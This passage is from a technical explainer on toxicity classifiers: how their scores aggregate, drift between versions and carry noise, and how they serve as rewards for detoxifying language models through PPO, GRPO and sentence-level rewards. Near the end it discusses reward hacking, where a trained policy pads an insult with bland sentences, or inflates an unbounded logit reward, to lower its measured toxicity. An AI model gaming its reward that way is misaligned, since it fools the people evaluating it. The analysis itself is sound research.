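Adding text can also raise scores. Mihaljević and Steffen appended the hashtag "#Juden" ("#Jews") to all 679 posts about antisemitism. The toxicity score rose by 0.08 on average, and the share of posts above 0.5 grew from 49% to 68%. Appending "#Israel" instead raised the score by 0.04 on average and the share to 57%. Scores changed most for short posts and hardly changed for posts of more than 2,000 characters.

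Some of this is justified, because adding "#Jews" to a post that attacks an unnamed group in coded language reveals the target and may make the post more offensive to readers too. But a quarter of the posts criticised antisemitism, and the hashtag doesn't make those more hostile.

### From sentences to a whole text

Researchers commonly score a text of several sentences by averaging the sentence scores, taking the highest one, or giving the classifier the whole text at once. The simple classifier from the section on short texts shows how far the results can differ. It starts from a logit of −2, adds 4.5 for a strong insult, and subtracts 0.1 for each harmless word.

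Suppose a comment reads: "Thank you for sending the report. You are an idiot. The figures on page two look right to me now." The three sentences have logits of −2.6, 2.2 and −3.0, which give scores of 0.07, 0.90 and 0.05. The whole comment contains one insult and 19 harmless words, so its logit is −2 + 4.5 − 1.9 = 0.6 and its score is 0.65. The table also includes two variations. The first adds three harmless ten-word sentences to this comment. The second is a different comment made up of three mildly rude seven-word sentences, each containing one word that adds 2.2 to the logit.

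| Comment | Mean | Maximum | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong insult in three sentences | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus three harmless sentences | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Three mildly rude sentences | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original comment counts as toxic by the maximum and the whole-text score but not by the mean. The mildly rude comment ranks as the least toxic of the three by the maximum, but as the most toxic by the mean and the whole-text score. Its whole-text score is higher than the score of any of its sentences because the three weak signals add up.

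The mean falls with every harmless sentence added, so it can't meet the third demand. The maximum doesn't fall, but every added sentence is another chance of a false alarm, just as every extra continuation is for expected maximum toxicity. Both rules also miss meaning that depends on several sentences, as when a writer quotes an insult and condemns it in the next sentence. A score for the whole text can in principle capture such meaning, but it is hard to predict how that score will relate to the sentence scores.

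*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* tested whether the average score of a text's chunks can replace its whole-text score. The researchers used Perspective to score ten documents of about 2,000 to 10,000 characters as a whole, then averaged the scores of their 2,000-character chunks and, separately, their 5,000-character chunks. The three methods ranked the documents in three different orders. For all five documents longer than 5,000 characters, the whole-text score was lower than both averages. The relative gap was largest for a 9,917-character document, which scored 0.09 as a whole but averaged 0.21 across the shorter chunks and 0.24 across the longer ones.

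None of the scores came near 0.5, but training-data filters can use much lower thresholds, as Welbl and colleagues' filters did. A filter set at 0.1 or 0.2 would keep the 9,917-character document if it used the whole-text score, but remove it if it used either average.

A character limit may explain these differences. While studying song lyrics on a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings noticed that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, although it accepted far longer ones. They reported this to Google as a bug, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation doesn't mention it. If the limit already applied when the ten documents were scored, each whole-text score would cover only the first few sentences, while the averages would cover several short samples from different places in the document. The experiment would then provide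 little evidence about how Perspective combines the parts of a text, because the whole-text scores would leave most of them out.

The limit does not affect the usual 20-token continuations, which are much shorter, but it does matter for a test by Zhang and colleagues. They had found that GPT-4's insults scored lower when they asked for longer responses, averaging 0.38 at about 528 words compared with 0.48 at about 20 words. To check whether Perspective gives long texts lower scores just because of their length, they repeated each short response 25 times to roughly match the length of the long ones. The repeated versions scored slightly higher than the originals.

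Repetition would change neither the mean nor the maximum, so Perspective follows neither rule exactly, though it comes close. The result also suggests that length alone does not lower the score and that the longer responses scored lower because of their content. But 501 characters hold only about four copies of a 20-word response. If the limit applied, the test measured the effect of four repetitions instead of 25, and the scores for the long responses reflect only their first 80 to 90 words.

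Many open classifiers have a fixed limit on input length too, so researchers must choose a rule for scoring longer texts. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) scored 73,089 peer reviews of computer-science papers with a classifier that reads 510 tokens at a time. The paper split longer reviews into overlapping windows and kept the highest score, so a whole review counts as toxic if one window does.

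Taking the maximum score across windows keeps the rest of a review from diluting an insult, but it gives longer reviews more chances of a false alarm. A 1,000-token review has three windows, so its chance of a false alarm can be up to three times that of a review that fits into one. Lu and colleagues report that toxicity in peer reviews rose after 2017, apart from a temporary drop in 2021. If reviews also became longer over those years, taking the maximum could account for part of the rise.

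## How noisy are toxicity scores, and where does the noise come from?

A fixed toxicity classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, sent 1,592 German newspaper comments to Perspective API three times, and its output did not change. OpenAI's Moderation API and its language model GPT-4o gave slightly different results from run to run.

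Noise in a toxicity score is error that varies from one text to the next. A classifier may score one harmless sentence 0.05 too high and a similar one 0.05 too low. Scoring the sentences again doesn't help, because the classifier gives the same scores with the same errors. The size of the error also depends on who defines the right answer and on which classifier and version a researcher uses. Some of this error follows a pattern, which makes it systematic error rather than noise.

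### Disagreement among raters

A score can only be too high or too low compared with a correct one, and the correct one comes from human raters, who often disagree. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as much as they would by chance.

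In their study of detoxified language models, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each continuation. They scored "not toxic" as 0, "not sure" as 0.5, and both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.49 for the standard model's texts and 0.48 for all models together, which they call fair and comparable to earlier work.

Suppose 20% of all ratings are "toxic" and the rest "not toxic". Two ratings drawn at random then differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. With an alpha of 0.49, two ratings of the same text differ 51% as often, or about 16% of the time. Raters agree the other 84% of the time, but mostly on texts that neither calls toxic. If one rater calls a text toxic, a second rater agrees only 59% of the time.

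Raters disagree even more about how toxic a text is. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, five people rated each comment on a five-step scale, and all five chose the same step for only 15% of the comments. The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of the comments, and raters were unanimous on 28% of those, or 15% of all comments. Nearly all the unanimous ratings were therefore "not at all toxic", and five people almost never agreed on how toxic a toxic comment was.

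A random sample of comments would show more agreement. The researchers took half of their comments from those with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, because a pilot had shown the most disagreement in that range.

Some of the disagreement depends on who the raters are, so a single score can't be right for all of them. With other characteristics held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times higher for LGBTQ+ participants than for others, and 1.84 times higher for people who considered religion very important than for those who did not. People who had been targets of toxic content were also more likely to call a comment toxic, while those who had only witnessed it were less likely to.

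Kumar and colleagues gave each participant a personal threshold for Perspective's scores. Average accuracy in predicting which comments a participant wanted removed rose from 0.37 with a shared threshold to 0.68 with personal ones. The shared threshold was a weak baseline, though, because it flagged so many comments that flagging none would have been more accurate.

The rest of the disagreement is closer to chance, and it affects labels that come from only a few people. If half of all readers would call a comment toxic, the share among ten raters typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.16, and the share among three raters by about 0.29. A network that learns from millions of labels can average out much of this noise, but the noise remains when researchers check single scores against a few raters, which makes classifiers look less accurate than they are.

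This is one reason Kumar and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) between Perspective's scores and their participants' ratings. Another is that the ratings measure severity, while the score estimates how many readers would object. Among comments that Perspective scored above 0.9, only about half had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or higher, a cutoff that excludes comments rated "slightly toxic".

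Raters who share detailed rules tend to agree more. Twelve experts, working under a lead moderator, labelled the German comments that Weber and colleagues used, and their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted much like alpha. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) is a study of chatbots in which three of its authors answered a yes-or-no question about each of 950 sentences. Even these close colleagues were far from unanimous, with a kappa of 0.63.

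### Disagreement among classifiers

Different classifiers also score the same text differently. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, scored five million US political tweets with three tools. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's Moderation API. *Get more for less* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.60 between Perspective and the Moderation API on a different sample of 10,000 texts.

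The squared correlation between two scores is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line formula can predict from the other. It is 72% for Perspective and Detoxify, 52% for Perspective and the Moderation API on the tweets, and 36% for Perspective and the Moderation API on the smaller sample. The average scores were 0.19 for Perspective, 0.11 for Detoxify and 0.12 for the Moderation API, so the same threshold can give quite different counts of toxic tweets.

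Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things rather than from error. OpenAI's tool has no toxicity score, so Habibi and colleagues used the highest of its category scores, which include violence and self-harm. A calm description of an injury could score high for violence without being rude to anyone.

Agreement between classifiers doesn't prove they are accurate either, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and can share Perspective's mistakes. Si and colleagues found that Perspective's yes-or-no labels matched those of ToxicBert, a model from the Detoxify family, 96.1% of the time. They matched those of a classifier built for chatbot safety 78.9% of the time. The table compares all three classifiers with the majority label from human raters. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the raters also found toxic, and recall is the share of toxic sentences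 that the classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ToxicBert | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Chatbot safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.27 |

About half of the sentences that Perspective or ToxicBert flagged were harmless according to the raters, and both missed about a third of the toxic ones. Since the two classifiers agree so often, they probably make many of the same mistakes, and a researcher who uses one to check the other would miss these shared errors.

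High agreement is also easy to reach when few texts are toxic. Perspective agreed with the human raters on 92.9% of the 950 sentences. Its precision and recall imply that the raters found only about 73 of them toxic, so a classifier that labeled every sentence non-toxic would have agreed with the raters 92% of the time.

How much classifiers disagree depends on the group that a text attacks. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems, including Perspective, on artificial sentences that combined a group with a hateful phrase. According to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania, the systems were fairly consistent for groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation, and much less so for groups defined by education, class or interests. Mistral's Moderation Endpoint was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech.

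### Changes between versions

Because Jigsaw retrains Perspective, even a researcher who uses only Perspective may be comparing scores from different classifiers. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,300 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the change was mostly a general downward shift rather than random scatter.

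The full sentences shifted in the same way. After rescoring, the top quarter of the scale held 5,228 sentences, down from 25,000, while the bottom quarter had grown to 48,600.

A general shift does little harm if all the scores in a comparison come from the same version. But HELM, the benchmark suite, kept the scores each language model received when it joined. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which changed 24 ranks, since a model's rank can change when its neighbours' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

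A difference of 0.017 amounted to twelve places in the ranking because many models had nearly the same toxic fraction. The least toxic models and those added recently hardly moved. HELM's ranking thus separated very toxic models from mostly harmless ones, but the order in the middle depended partly on when each model was scored.

The same problem can favor new detoxification methods in comparisons with older ones. The paper that introduced one such method, UDDIA, took its competitors' scores from a 2021 paper instead of rescoring their texts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts with the same version of the classifier, months after UDDIA was published, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Its competitors' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less well with them than in the published results. DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, compared better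 than before.

Rescoring only the continuations causes a different error. Studies usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If the prompts keep their old scores, the toxic group includes thousands of prompts that the new version scores as non-toxic. These prompts lead to fewer toxic continuations, so the language model looks safer. When Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the prompts, measured toxicity rose again, especially for toxic prompts.

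Version changes can also make trends over time hard to interpret. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) measures incivility mainly with the language model GPT-4.1 and uses Perspective as a check. With Perspective, the trend over time disappeared (an odds ratio of 1.00, where 1 means no change). The paper attributes this to retraining and to Perspective's weaker coverage of languages other than English. Retraining can explain the result only if the researchers collected the scores at different times, because a single version would score old and new texts the same way. The missing trend could also mean that incivility didn't rise.

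Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all texts in a comparison at the same time and to publish the date of scoring. After Perspective shuts down, older results from different versions can be compared only if someone rescores the original texts with another classifier.

### Classifiers built on another model's embeddings

Downloading a classifier and keeping its weights fixed prevents version changes only if the download includes every part of the classifier. Some safety classifiers consist of a simple formula added to a language model. The language model turns a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text, and the formula turns the embedding into a score. When a developer updates the language model, the embeddings change and the formula may no longer fit them.

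Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem with 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They trained a classifier on embeddings from Qwen language models, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. Without noise, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the embeddings lowered the AUC by less than 5%, but a standard deviation of 0.028 lowered it to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

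The classifier's confidence scores gave little sign of the failure. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily miss such a failure, but would see it immediately by testing the classifier on a small set of labelled comments.

The study is weaker evidence that ordinary updates cause this much damage, because its noise of 0.02 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, rather than the roughly one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Noise of that size in each of the embedding's 896 numbers has a combined length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, while the embedding itself has a length of 1.

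It is also hard to explain why the AUC reportedly collapsed even when the researchers added the same fixed vector to every embedding, since this changes all logits by nearly the same amount and should barely affect the ranking. The researchers caution that real updates may behave differently from the simulated noise. It isn't safe to assume that an embedding-based classifier will still work after an update, but how often real updates break one is unknown.

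### Calibration within groups

A classifier that is well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated for a small group of texts. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort texts into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of toxic texts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of texts in it. An error of 0.05 means that the average score and the share of toxic texts differ by five percentage points on average.

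Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 comments. The calibration error was only 0.013 overall, but it was higher for all eight identity groups in the test, from 0.039 for comments that mention women to 0.144 for comments that mention Jewish people. The overall error was lower because 91% of the test comments mentioned no identity group.

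These group figures are probably too high, because each group had only 83 to 566 comments. Spread evenly over 15 bins, the 83 comments that mention Jewish people would average five or six per bin. If five comments each have a 30% chance of being toxic, the share that turns out toxic differs from 0.3 by 0.17 on average, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a calibration error in a small group. The effect is smaller in practice because most comments fall into a few low-score bins. Surana reports that the differences from other comments are statistically significant, but the resampling method used to test this does not remove the upward bias.

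Small samples inflate all the results, so comparisons between classifiers on the same comments are more reliable. Surana trained two more classifiers with methods meant to reduce bias. One method, reweighting, gives more weight to comments from rare groups. The other, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), keeps adding weight to whichever group the classifier currently handles worst. The table shows the results, with the 276 comments that mention white people as the example group.

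| Measure | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Calibration error, no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Extra calibration error, white people mentioned | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Chance that a toxic comment without an identity term outscores a harmless one that mentions white people | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
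| Harmless comments mentioning white people that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both methods improved the ranking but caused problems that the ranking alone would not have shown. Reweighting tripled the extra calibration error for this group. Group DRO nearly removed the difference between groups by making calibration bad for everyone. Both methods also scored about a tenth of the group's harmless comments above 0.9, which almost never happened with standard training.

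Surana also tried to correct the scores after training by dividing all logits by one constant. The best constant was 1 for all three classifiers, so the scores stayed the same. A single constant can't correct an error that affects only some groups.

Another remedy is abstention, in which the classifier doesn't classify texts whose scores are close to 0.5. With standard training, leaving out the least certain 30% of comments reduced the error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. But for comments that mention white people, the error rate never fell below 14%, no matter how many comments the classifier left out. Many of the errors in this group had scores far from 0.5, so abstention didn't catch them. With Group DRO, abstention raised the overall error rate, because confidence no longer indicated which classifications were correct.

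### How noise inflates the maximum

The effect of noise on a language model's toxicity results depends on the metric. In an average, upward and downward errors largely cancel out. But expected maximum toxicity uses the highest of 25 scores, which is likely to have a large upward error.

Suppose all 25 continuations of a prompt have a true toxicity of 0.20, and the classifier adds an independent error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. The average score is still close to 0.20. But the highest of 25 such errors is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum score is 0.20 + 1.97 × 0.05, or about 0.30, a third of which is noise. The table shows how the excess over the true toxicity grows with the number of continuations and the size of the errors.

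| Continuations per prompt | Excess with errors of 0.05 | Excess with errors of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

With errors of 0.05, a model would therefore look 0.04 less toxic with HELM's five continuations than with the original 25, even if its text were equally toxic every time. An error of 0.05 is not extreme. Kumar and colleagues found a typical difference of 0.12 between Perspective's scores and average human ratings for comments that scored below 0.1, though having only five raters caused part of this difference.

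The calculation assumes independent errors, which is not quite realistic. Continuations of the same prompt often share a topic, so an identity term in the prompt may raise all 25 scores together. A shared error raises the average as much as the maximum, so only the part of the error that differs between continuations adds to the excess. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Real scores also can't go below 0 or above 1, so their errors don't exactly follow a normal distribution.

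Noise raises the expected maximum less when the continuations differ more in true toxicity. If their true toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.10, errors of 0.05 add only about 0.02, because the most toxic text usually still gets the highest score. If the standard deviation is only 0.02, the same errors add about 0.07. A detoxified model that writes uniformly harmless text is in the second situation, so its expected maximum toxicity can't fall much further even if its texts continue to improve.

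Toxicity probability can be even more sensitive. If all continuations have a true toxicity of 0.40, independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 push only 2.3% of scores over the threshold of 0.5. With 25 continuations per prompt, that is enough for 44% of prompts to be wrongly counted as producing toxic text.

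## How is a toxicity score turned into a reward, and what has training on it achieved?

The simplest way to turn a toxicity score into a reward is to subtract it from one, so a text that scores 0.2 gets a reward of 0.8. Training on such rewards lowered measured toxicity in most published experiments, often by more than half. But many of these experiments used GPT-2 or other small models, and in several, the classifier that provided the reward also measured the resulting toxicity.

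### The objective and one training step

Given a prompt *x*, the policy π writes a text *y* and receives a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). Training searches for the policy that maximises

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average reward over all prompts and all the texts the policy might write, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. One training step looks like this:

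1. The program draws a batch of prompts, such as sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. The policy writes one or more continuations of each prompt, picking every token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. The classifier scores each continuation. The program converts the score into a reward and subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single text is β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)].
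4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that texts with better rewards than expected become more likely and texts with worse rewards become less likely.

Suppose the policy is now 20 times as likely to write a certain text as the original model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.15. If the text has a toxicity score of 0.2, its reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 before the penalty and 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 after it.

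The algorithm uses only the number that the classifier returns, so researchers could train on Perspective API without access to the model behind it.

In theory, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

With β = 0.1, if one text's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was in the original model. This factor depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so an error that adds the same constant to every score does no harm.

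### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a separate network, the value model, to estimate the reward that an unfinished text will lead to. The advantage *A* of a token is roughly the amount by which the result exceeded that estimate. For each token, PPO maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the text. The clip function replaces any value of ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. For example, if ε is 0.1 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising the probability to 0.11 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* that this limit prevents large updates that could make the policy worse.

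Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy generates several texts for the same prompt, often eight, and the advantage of each text is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four texts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the advantages are 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71. GRPO then clips its updates as PPO does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The group then provides no signal for updating the policy, whether its texts are all safe or all unsafe.

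### A worked example: Hugging Face's TRL

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* describes a complete experiment with TRL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. The reward comes from LFTW R4 Target, a hate speech classifier developed from the Dynabench project.

Before reinforcement learning, the models rarely wrote text that this classifier scored as toxic. On a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, the average score of their continuations ranged from 0.008 for BLOOM 560M to 0.020 for GPT-Neo 125M. If nearly all texts get the same reward, the policy has little to learn from. Hugging Face therefore trained only on prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3 in the dataset, which lead to toxic continuations more often. It cut the prompts to 10 to 15 tokens and let the policy write about 30 more. Longer prompts did not affect convergence, but they led the policy to write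 more toxic text.

#### Why raw logits worked better than probabilities

Hugging Face tried three rewards: the probability of the label "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit for "neutral". Training went most smoothly with the raw logit. Hugging Face doesn't explain why in the documentation, but saturation is a likely reason. The table shows the three rewards for five texts, on the assumption that the sigmoid of the logit is the probability of "neutral". The sign of the logarithm is reversed so that a higher value is better.

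| Logit for "neutral" | Probability of "neutral" | Minus the log of the toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

The probability barely changes with the logit at either extreme. Raising the logit from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016 to the probability, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1 cancels that gain if the logarithm in the penalty is just 0.16 higher for the better text. At the toxic end, the reward barely rises when a policy that writes very toxic text makes it slightly less toxic, so the reward gives little guidance where the most improvement is needed.

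The logarithm solves this problem for harmless texts but not for very toxic ones. Lowering β would not solve it either, because that would magnify the large differences in the middle of the scale as well as the small ones at the ends. The logit has the same slope everywhere.

The raw logit has drawbacks too. It has no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising its reward by making harmless text score as even more harmless, even if no reader would notice a difference. TRL's code also uses only one of the classifier's two logits, while the probability depends on the difference between them, so two texts with the same reward can have different toxicity scores.

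#### Did toxicity fall?

Hugging Face tested the trained models by giving them toxic comments from another dataset, wiki_toxic, and scoring 400 continuations per model. It published the mean and standard deviation of the scores, which allow a rough significance test. Assuming all the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two means is √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/400], where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations before and after training.

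| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Drop | Standard error | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.9 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop in GPT-Neo 2.7B but could easily explain the one in GPT-J. The samples may not be fully independent, because a model and its trained version probably continued the same comments. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for GPT-J would shrink to 0.015, and the drop would still be only 1.3 standard errors.

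Hugging Face also notes that the gap for GPT-J is less clear. It had frozen some of the model's layers to save memory, and it suggests training more of them. The three models in the table were the best from a larger number of runs, so the average run probably did worse.

#### Which classifier graded the result?

According to the documentation, the scores come from the toxicity metric in Hugging Face's "evaluate" library. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists LFTW R4 Target as the metric's default classifier, the same one that gave the reward.

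The evaluation script appears to use a different classifier. *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023) fits the documentation's description: it takes toxic comments from wiki_toxic, has each model write 30 tokens, and uses 400 samples. But it loads a classifier that detects whether a Danish text is offensive, according to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*.

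The models in the experiment write English, and the Danish classifier can barely tell a harmless English sentence from an insulting one. Hugging Face's code for the metric includes scores for two examples:

| Sentence | Danish classifier | LFTW R4 Target |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| "he is a douchebag" | 0.020 | 0.856 |

The choice of the Danish classifier was probably an accident. The metric's documentation uses it to show how to load a custom model, and ybelkada reported in *The example script seems to not work* that this example crashed. The evaluation script loads a copy of the metric from ybelkada's account.

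If the Danish classifier produced the scores in the published table, the result for GPT-Neo 2.7B shows that training changed the model's text, but not that the text became less toxic. If LFTW R4 Target produced them, the result shows that training raised the model's reward on new prompts. No independent English classifier checked the outcome in either case.

### A reward after every sentence

A whole-text reward arrives only after the last token, so if one sentence contains an insult and the rest are harmless, the reward doesn't indicate which sentence lowered it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead gave the policy a reward after each sentence, a method they call Fine-Grained RLHF.

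Let *P*ⱼ be Perspective's score for the first *j* sentences of a text. The reward for sentence *j* is the score before it minus the score after it:

*r*ⱼ = *P*ⱼ₋₁ − *P*ⱼ

A sentence that raises the running score gets a negative reward, and one that lowers it gets a positive reward. Wu and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 Large, which wrote up to 48 tokens per prompt. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the whole-text reward, 1 − *P*, and with GeDi and DExperts, which steer a model's choice of words without retraining it. The table gives the highest toxicity among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

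| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.8 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.8 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| PPO, sentence-level rewards | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Across three training runs, sentence-level rewards lowered toxicity by an average of 58% and whole-text rewards by an average of 32%. Perspective both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so these figures show that the policy learned to lower Perspective's scores on new prompts, but not how much of the drop a human reader would notice.

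#### Why the sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward

In the sum of all the sentence rewards, every running score except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(*P*₀ − *P*₁) + (*P*₁ − *P*₂) + … + (*P*ₙ₋₁ − *P*ₙ) = *P*₀ − *P*ₙ

There is no text before the first sentence, so *P*₀ can be set to 0 and the sum is −*P*ₙ. The whole-text reward, 1 − *P*ₙ, differs only by the constant 1, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Both rewards therefore favour the same policy, provided that the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards. Cao and colleagues mention a more general result from 1999 by Ng and colleagues, who proved that certain intermediate rewards speed up training without changing the best policy.

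The advantage of sentence-level rewards must therefore come from their timing. If the second sentence contains an insult, the penalty arrives at the end of that sentence, so the algorithm doesn't need many examples to identify which part of the text caused it. Wu and colleagues found that toxicity fell much faster in training with sentence-level rewards than with a whole-text reward, though with enough training the whole-text reward might reduce toxicity as much. Sentence-level rewards also take more computation, because the classifier has to score a three-sentence text three times.

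#### A reward for diluting an insult

Suppose a text has three sentences, and the running score starts at 0 and then goes to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.30.

| Sentence | Running score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Insult | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Bland ending | 0.30 | +0.15 |

The bland ending receives a reward of 0.15 even though it does not withdraw or soften the insult. It lowers the toxicity score only because the classifier scores the whole text, and adding harmless words to an insult can lower that score.

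A whole-text reward has the same weakness. A policy that stops after the insult earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and one that adds the bland sentence earns 0.70. But the sentence-level reward directly rewards the bland sentence, so a policy could learn to pad faster. Scoring each sentence by itself would remove the incentive, but it would also ignore context. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the 48-token limit left little room for padding.

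#### Errors in the difference between two scores

Each sentence reward after the first is the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the reward's error has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07.

Errors that two neighbouring running scores share cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If an identity term in the first sentence raises every running score by 0.10, it lowers the first sentence's reward by 0.10 and leaves the later rewards unchanged. If the errors of two neighbouring scores have a correlation of *c*, the noise in their difference is √(2(1 − *c*)) times the noise in one score. At a correlation of 0.5 this factor is 1, and at 0.9 it is 0.45. Neighbouring running scores cover mostly the same words, so their errors are probably correlated, and a sentence reward may well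 be less noisy than a single score. The correlation is likely to be weakest near the start of a text, where each new sentence is a large part of the text so far.

The errors also cancel when the sentence rewards are added up. If a running score is 0.05 too high, the sentence before it gets 0.05 too little reward and the sentence after it gets 0.05 too much. The total for the whole text contains only the error of the last score, as with a whole-text reward. Errors in earlier scores only shift credit between neighbouring sentences.

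#### Rewards for single phrases

Cao and colleagues kept one minus Perspective's score as the reward for the whole text, and added smaller rewards for phrases that a critic language model marked in the policy's output. In one set-up GPT-3.5 was the critic for GPT-2 Large, and in another Llama 2 was both policy and critic.

The additional rewards made training more efficient. The critic's rewards alone worked better than Perspective's score alone, even though Perspective was also used to evaluate the results. This supports the view that locating the toxic words matters at least as much as scoring the whole text precisely. However, the critic's rewards may partly depend on Perspective's score, because the method allows the critic's prompt to include the whole-text reward.

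### Quark and Reinforce-Detoxify

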